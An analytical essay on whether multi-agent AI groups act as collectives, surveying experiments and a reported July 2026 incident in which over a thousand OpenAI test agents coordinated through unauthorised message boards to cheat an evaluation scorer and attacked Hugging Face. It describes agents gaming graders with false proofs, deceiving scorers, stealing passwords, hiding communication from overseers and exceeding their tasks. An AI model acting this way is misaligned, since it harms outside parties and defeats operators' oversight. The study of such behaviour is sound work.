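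This may show only that more intelligent agents read lists more carefully, not that they form stronger collectives. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reanalysed the experiment and found that agents recognised a strong majority, such as 75 to 25, in groups of any size. Only weak majorities became harder to detect as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues had found that the models could do simple counting tasks about equally well at any length. The two findings are compatible if a model can count opinions when asked to, but doesn't do so when asked for its own opinion. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues found that models measured blocks less carefully when the measuring was part of a larger task.

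Agreement is also harder when there is no obvious majority to join. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of agents could agree on a number when none of them had a stake in which number it was. Over hundreds of simulations, the agents did not agree reliably, and larger groups did worse. They ran out of time or stopped getting closer to agreement more often than they settled on a corrupted value, which was rare.

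The comparison with a magnet is a clear argument that the agents merely conform, because iron reaches a consensus without choosing anything and the same equation describes the agents. The two processes still differ, since an agent reads a list of opinions and an atom doesn't. But this experiment couldn't have revealed a collective choice even if the agents were capable of one, because neither option was better. A more revealing version would make the minority's option better and tell only a few agents why. A group that merely conformed would stay with the majority, while one that could weigh reasons should change sides once the explanation had spread.

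As it stands, the experiment shows modest external independence, because no outsider picks the winning option, but hardly any internal independence, because a group that has reached consensus holds the same view as each of its members.

### Groups that divide the work

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a game in which conformity would be a handicap. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses or communicate, and they don't know the size of the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten always guessed the same number, their total would be a multiple of ten, so they could never hit a target of 63. To reach it, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

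Riedl compared three sets of instructions. The first explained only the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation, a personality and values. The third added an instruction for each agent to think about what the others might do and how its own actions might affect the result.

To look for synergy, meaning information that exists only in the agents' combination, Riedl first converted each guess into its distance from an equal share of the target. With a target of 60, the equal share is 6, so a guess of 8 becomes +2. One test took the agents in pairs, sorted their distances into high and low, and measured how much the two current positions together revealed about the two next positions that neither revealed alone. Another test covered the whole group:

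score = information the group's error gives about its next error − sum of the information each agent's guess gives about that error

Suppose the group's error gives 0.6 bits of information about its next error, and each of the ten guesses gives 0.04 bits. The score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the group's total predicts its own future better than the separate guesses do. If the guesses all carried the same information and each gave 0.1 bits, the score would be 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. A group can therefore score below zero even when it has some synergy, which is one reason Riedl used several tests. Another test compared sets of three agents with the best pair among them.

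Short games can produce apparent synergy by chance. Riedl therefore recalculated the scores after shuffling which agent made which guess, and again after moving the agents' sequences of guesses out of step with one another. Games with real coordination should score higher than their scrambled versions.

The groups showed evidence of synergy under all three sets of instructions, but they behaved quite differently. With the plain instructions, the agents' behaviour was linked over time but poorly directed towards the target. Personas gave the agents stable differences, but these fitted together in a way that served the goal only when the agents were also told to think about the others. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reviews the experiment, neither synergy nor similarity between agents predicted success by itself, but the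 combination did (p = 0.014).

This result is better evidence of internal independence than two opinions and a majority, because studying each agent separately would miss part of what the group does. But the group had little external independence. Riedl could turn a loose set of agents into an integrated group by adding an instruction to a prompt, and could presumably reverse the change by deleting it. Riedl also set the target, and the agents could not discuss whether to pursue it.

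### What the members leave behind

Riedl's agents left nothing for others to use, but SwarmWorld, an MIT experiment from August 2026, placed 200 agents in a simulated world where they could build working devices. Its four conditions separated talking to other agents from inheriting their work. According to a summary by Envisioning, a website about emerging technology, agents usually began to reuse a device because they had come across it, not because another agent had told them about it. They could also run the control programs that other agents had written, not just copy a device's appearance.

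Connected societies developed a broader and more resilient range of technology than agents working alone. The comparison used the best results from many isolated agents, which allows for the fact that two hundred separate attempts will usually produce something better than one, even without cooperation. Isolated agents were still competitive at producing the single best device. The researchers call the result "a bounded form of swarm advantage", in a passage quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes. They also report that some agents came to specialise in exploring, building, maintaining things or passing on culture without being assigned these roles.

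Unassigned roles are a kind of internal organisation, but they may belong either to the group or to the agents that fill them. Lewis-Martin's idea of a position that different members can fill suggests a test. An experimenter could remove every agent that does repairs. If other agents took over the repairs, then went back to their earlier work when the original agents returned, the role would seem to belong to the group.

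In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) ran groups of three agents that remembered nothing from one turn to the next. The agents could send messages and edit a shared store of text, which gradually decayed unless they maintained it. With very little prompting, they cooperated, worked out ways to manage the store, and wrote complex texts that changed over time. Jones and Hauert compare the agents to termites, which coordinate their building through the traces they leave in their surroundings.

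This is close to starting a fresh copy and letting it read only the swarm's message board. No agent remembered the group's customs, so they must have survived in the shared text. The customs were therefore independent of the members, but the explanation is fairly ordinary. Developers train language models to continue text, so an agent that finds half a story in a store will probably continue it. One could test how much the group contributed by starting several groups with the same empty store. Similar customs across the groups would reflect the model, while different customs would more likely have come from the groups themselves.

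### A group that turned against itself

The agents in Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026) did not all come to behave the same way. Clark (2026) describes the set-up in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*. A hundred agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, some simple and some unsolved. They had a public message board, private messages, and a library that automatically published every proof that a grading program accepted. Their instructions forbade any attempt to get round the grader. The first agent to submit an accepted proof for a problem closed it to the others.

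The agents correctly solved 37 problems in just under an hour. Then one of them found a way to make the grader accept false proofs. Others learned the method from the library and from messages, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false proofs for the remaining 34 problems. DeepMind's researchers grouped the agents by how they responded.

| Response | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
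| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the method |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working without noticing |

The agents that started breaking the rule may have been conforming, but they may also have been trying to win. Some reasoned that the threat of punishment was a bluff, because they could see other agents breaking the rule without consequences. They also saw honest work go to waste when another agent closed the problem with a false proof. Repeating the experiment without closing solved problems would help to separate the two motives, since agents that still switched would be more likely to be imitating the others.

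The whistleblowers are harder to explain by conformity. One checked proofs in the library and warned other agents privately. Another confirmed that the method worked, declined to use it and posted a public warning. Some filed complaints, suggested repairs to the grader, or asked the organisers to remove the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. At least one announced a boycott and stopped proving theorems. None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was reading the complaints during the run, and the agents could not remove a false proof or penalise the agent that submitted it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so one unusual agent is unlikely to account for it.

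Agents running on the same model evidently don't always behave the same way. These agents had different personas and saw different things, and most of the unaware ones might have cheated or objected if they had opened the library at the right moment. The whistleblowers show that some agents can act independently of the group, but disagreement among members isn't collective autonomy. The swarm as a whole had no settled view on whether to cheat and no way of reaching one.

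DeepMind's proposals aim to close this gap. They draw on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities govern shared resources, and treat the library as such a resource. One proposal is graduated sanctions, which become heavier with repeated offences. For example, an agent might lose its credit for a problem after a first false proof and be barred from the library for a day after a second. Another is collective-choice rules, which let the agents help make the rules that apply to them. The researchers also want agents to have attractive but monitored communication channels. As The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* explains, the whistleblowers organised through the same open channels that had spread the cheating, and agents without such channels may build hidden ones.

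In de Haan's terms, such rules would make the swarm less like a mob and more like an organised group, because it could change course even if some members objected. If the 38 agents that knew about the false proofs had voted in line with their conduct, they would have banned the proofs by 24 to 14. A different swarm might have voted the other way. The proposals would increase the group's capacity to govern itself, while the monitored channels would keep it open to outside correction. The case study can't show whether the proposals would work.

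### Conformity and the experimenters' goals

Mixing different models in one group is another way to separate the group's influence from the model's. *Emergence World* (2026) compares several simulated societies, most of which ran on a single model. In the mixed society, two agents running Gemini committed 216 of the 237 explicit rule violations, while two running Claude committed 3 in 8,168 actions. Strong conformity should have brought these rates closer together, but the Gemini agents' rate fell only from 5.3 per cent in a Gemini-only society to 4.2 per cent in the mixed one. Some agents that had followed the rules among copies of themselves behaved differently after long contact with other models. With so few agents per model, the results can't show how much the group matters in general, but the choice of model seems to have mattered more here.

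Agents therefore don't conform to the same degree in every situation. Joining the majority makes sense when the options are equally good and the only goal is to agree. DeepMind's agents had an instruction that gave them a reason to resist, and many did. Conformity can also be part of a collective choice, as it is among honeybee scouts, who follow one another's dances but inspect the sites themselves. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had nothing to inspect, while DeepMind's whistleblowers checked the proofs but had no procedure for turning their findings into a decision.

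The objection that experimenters set the task is harder to answer. Ashery and colleagues rewarded agents for choosing matching letters, Riedl supplied a target, and DeepMind supplied the problems and the credit for solving them. The groups chose only the means to these ends or arbitrary details. Even the cheating, which DeepMind had forbidden, was a way to get the credit it offered.

A simple change to the naming game would show whether a group can keep a convention the experimenter doesn't want. Once a group had agreed on a letter, the program could start rewarding mismatches. If the group dropped its letter immediately, it would have been using it only to score points. But the group might keep the letter even though it scored worse, long after the old rewards had passed out of its members' five-game memories, and newcomers might adopt it too. The group would then have a custom of its own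 that no longer served the experimenter's goal, even if that custom was only a habit.

*Emergence World* contains a possible example of a project that nobody assigned. Over several weeks, two agents running Claude developed what looks like a joint research programme. One of them wrote a paper that built on four earlier papers written inside the simulation, including one by the other agent. Since both ran on Claude, they may have had the same interests from the start. An experimenter could test this by putting copies of the two agents in separate worlds, so that they never met, and seeing whether each began the same research alone.

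## What has been observed when AI agents work in large groups

In these experiments, the researchers decided which agents would meet and what they would work on. In July 2026, a larger group formed by accident during tests in which OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 agents found one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

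The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. That was too much to read in the time, so they left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR warns that the copies may have overstated how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report.

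The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that could solve their tasks evidently had little reason to look for help.

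The main message board began when an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. According to a summary by the Redwood member of the team, Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way to produce the flag for any task within four hours. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but the paper that describes ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to deceive this scorer, although OpenAI wasn't running that check. Hundreds of agents shared this mistake, but it was hardly a group belief in List and Pettit's sense, because each agent could have picked it up from the paper.

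### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and permission to use far more computing power. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The successor then gave out hundreds of assignments, mostly on ways to make a cheat look like an honest solution. METR estimates that it issued about 20 per cent of all assignments on July 9 and about 5 per cent by July 11. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to the successor. It was influential, but it didn't direct the whole group as an orchestrator would. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, where participants specialised in what they called lanes.

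Agents also picked up customs from one another. On July 9 an agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created its own because the main message list had become too long. These two agents probably had the same idea because they shared a model. But some hours later, another agent found someone's mailbox and wrote that it would follow the new convention, so by then the custom was spreading by imitation. Agents eventually sent more than 19,000 messages this way.

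On July 13, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages with a cryptographic key so that readers could check who wrote them. A later set of agents found the board and adopted the practice. METR didn't study these newcomers, because they arrived after the period that OpenAI had agreed to open to investigation, but they come close to being the fresh copies that would show whether a custom belongs to the group.

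Some jobs could pass from one agent to another, like the positions in Lewis-Martin's painting business. In one team, only one agent was supposed to change a shared file. The file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule, so it looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked its teammate and accepted the takeover. Other agents treated the rules as a formality. One announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody replied.

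Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs. The attack then faded, but this may have been because the agents had found little of use to them and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, rather than because they had lost their leaders. The agents still running turned back to an earlier target and a new coordinator emerged, so the organisation could evidently survive the loss of its leaders, at least for a day or so.

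### Accepting a loss for the group

In their reasoning and messages, the agents called themselves a "collective", a "swarm" and a "team", and called one another "peers". This is weak evidence that they formed a unit, because language models are trained on a lot of text about teams, and these agents also used "we" to refer to a single agent. For example, one wrote that "we" had a very large budget left and that sacrificing it would help the team but forfeit "our" chance.

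What they gave up for one another is better evidence. Some experiments could work only if an agent risked failing its own task. To find out how the scorer operated, for instance, an agent had to submit its work, which ended its run, and leave behind a small program that would report to the others. It could never use the answer itself. PHASEONE10841's successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents that had little computing budget left. METR describes several cases:

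- One team told an agent to proceed only if it would "accept permadeath", meaning that it could not recover if the experiment failed. The agent thought its own task was already lost and decided to run the experiment.
- An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against it but that fairness and the benefit to others were in favour. It appears to have agreed, though METR could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.
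- An agent tried something that risked an irreversible crash, and never reported back. The others concluded that it was gone for good and warned everyone not to repeat the attempt.
- The agent that first proposed the reporting programs removed its own one shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

An agent that cared only about its own score would not have volunteered for any of this. But the agents often estimated that they had little to lose, because many believed the scorer would fail them anyway. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and an experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes to gain 3 for the others. One agent with a large budget reasoned similarly: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

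That calculation makes sense only if an agent values other agents' results, and nothing in the ExploitGym task told the agents to do so. The losses are therefore more informative than the division of labour, which a selfish agent might join for what it got in return. METR reviewed the agents' exchanges and found that they rarely traded favours explicitly. It also didn't notice agents taking advantage of others' work without contributing.

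How much these agents were sacrificing also depends on whether the individual is the instance or the model, since "permadeath" ended only one run.

### An inherited goal or a new one

To find out why agents attacked Hugging Face, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

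| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help peers or strengthen the group | 21 |

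For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for roughly 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR concludes that the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on stealing answers. On either account, the agents were trying to pass the test, as OpenAI had told them to. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's earlier statement that the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira's comment that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

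If so, Hugging Face was to the agents roughly what Sheffield is to the navigation program. PHASEONE10841's successor behaved as this comparison predicts. It hoped Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the program it had to break into, sent agents to check, and seems to have lost interest when they found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of time.

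On the opposing reading, the group had acquired goals that nobody assigned. Experts told CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, that the incident shows swarms could put their own goals first or defy their operators. One of them, the AI safety researcher David Krueger, compares a swarm to a bee colony, whose members all work for the hive and may be "better viewed as having one single mind". The table gives this reading some support. Two thirds of the agents wanted infrastructure or passwords in general, and the agent that got deepest early on only vaguely hoped to find something useful, though it noted that it could "help broader ecosystem". OpenAI had asked each agent to solve one task and none to look for a cheat that would work for everyone. OpenAI writes that messages from peers caused models to deviate from their goal, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls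 their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

"Misaligned", though, can describe an agent that cheats in order to pass or one that stops trying to pass and pursues something else. Most of these agents were closer to the first kind. The general cheat was a joint project that the group set for itself, but each agent pursued it as a way to get its own pass. Krueger's comparison to a colony also fits the agents' organisation better than their goals. A colony works to keep itself going, whereas these agents preserved notes and shared tools mainly to cheat.

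The inherited goal less easily explains why some agents kept working for the others after giving up on their own tasks. Concern for peers is the best candidate for a goal that nobody assigned, although it was the main motive of very few agents in the sample. An experiment could test for such goals by telling the agents halfway through that all of them had passed. Agents that wanted only to pass should then stop, so any that kept collecting passwords or improving the group's tools would have some further goal.

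### How freely the agents joined

Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly took part. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Conformity probably contributed, as did the agents' very similar reasons to join. Most had the same kind of impossible task and ran on the same model.

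Open dissent was rare. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part, and another that carried on but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they could see no way to report anything, whereas DeepMind's whistleblowers had a way to complain.

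The group did once limit itself on moral grounds. An agent found that it could send email from a computer the group had taken over, and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the plan. The agent that objected had found the passwords that made the attack on Hugging Face possible. It could evidently object to a method on moral grounds, but in the exchanges METR reports, nobody asked the group to reconsider whether to cheat at all.

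This falls well short of rational self-government. Individual agents could question what they were doing, and a few changed course, but the group's only procedures were for avoiding clashes and approving particular steps. The group also had little self-maintenance autonomy. Agents replaced missing teammates and backed up their notes, but OpenAI supplied every computer they ran on.

The swarm's operational autonomy is much clearer. It worked for about five days without human direction, and OpenAI says it discovered suspicious activity on July 19, almost a week after the attack had ended. The group was in one respect more autonomous than its members, since many of them were following another agent's assignments. Feng and colleagues' scale allows for this combination.

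### Training for teamwork

OpenAI had been teaching its models to cooperate, so none of this means that clever agents will form a collective whenever they meet. In interviews reported by the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. He called this very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

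Those earlier models are a problem for the view that collective behaviour follows unavoidably from intelligence. They were good at solving problems but bad at working together, so at least at their level, problem-solving ability did not bring cooperation with it. Brown attributed the later success mainly to the models having become more general and more powerful, which suggests that capability helps. But capability can make training effective without making it unnecessary, just as most children can learn the violin at eight and not at one, but still need lessons.

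OpenAI traces the unauthorised cooperation to the same source. When it reviewed old training runs, it found rare cases in which agents had improvised ways to communicate while the official tool was switched off. Some of them did better on their tasks as a result, and training reinforced the behaviour. In one run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but there was a sharp rise in more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not supposed to share. OpenAI believes that the models had generalised from exercises in which cooperation was rewarded.

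This probably explains the concern for peers as well. If so, the concern came from the agents' training, in a form their developers had not intended, rather than from any instruction or from intelligence alone. That origin doesn't by itself settle whether the concern is the agents' own.

There is no sign that OpenAI trained its models to set up mailboxes, appoint recruiters or sign messages. The agents seem to have worked these out from general knowledge once they had a reason to cooperate. To separate the effect of training from that of general knowledge, researchers could take equally capable models, train only some of them for teamwork, and give all of them impossible tasks and a shared message board. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen, and its researchers could not run the model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated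 it.

### Large groups with an assigned task

Two months later, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. This group was many times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI had assembled it and chosen its problem. According to Understanding AI, Brown attributed less than 10 per cent of the achievement to the use of many agents, as opposed to the power of the underlying model, and thought that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well.

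Other results also suggest that large groups mainly save time. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were well ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 or 30 caught up when they had longer. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, describes such diminishing returns with a number that economists use for human teams. In its usual form,

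speed of a group = speed of one agent × N^λ

where N is the number of agents. If λ is 1, a hundred agents work a hundred times as fast as one. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for people, so a hundred of them would work 10 to 25 times as fast.

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, however, found that teams beat single agents on some tests even when the single agents had plenty of time, and that only a team could finish one of the tasks. The July agents illustrate why this can happen. No agent could observe what the scorer did after its own run ended, however capable it was or however long it worked, but a group could, because some members were still running when others had finished.

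Even just saving time is worth a lot of money, so companies have good reason to keep training models to work in groups. This creates pressure towards collective operational autonomy, whether or not intelligence produces such autonomy by itself.

Developers can also change how such agents behave without making them less intelligent. OpenAI reports that in ExploitGym tests, its models' tendency to break into outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software its customers use. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is partly a design decision, though the result is preliminary and comes from the company that would benefit most from it.

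Making each agent a hundred times less likely to misbehave may also do less for a large group than it appears to. If 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 100 chance of starting an unauthorised message board, about 200 of them will do so. If the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, the expected number is only two, but there is still an 86 per cent chance that at least one agent starts a board. The others then need only find it to use it.
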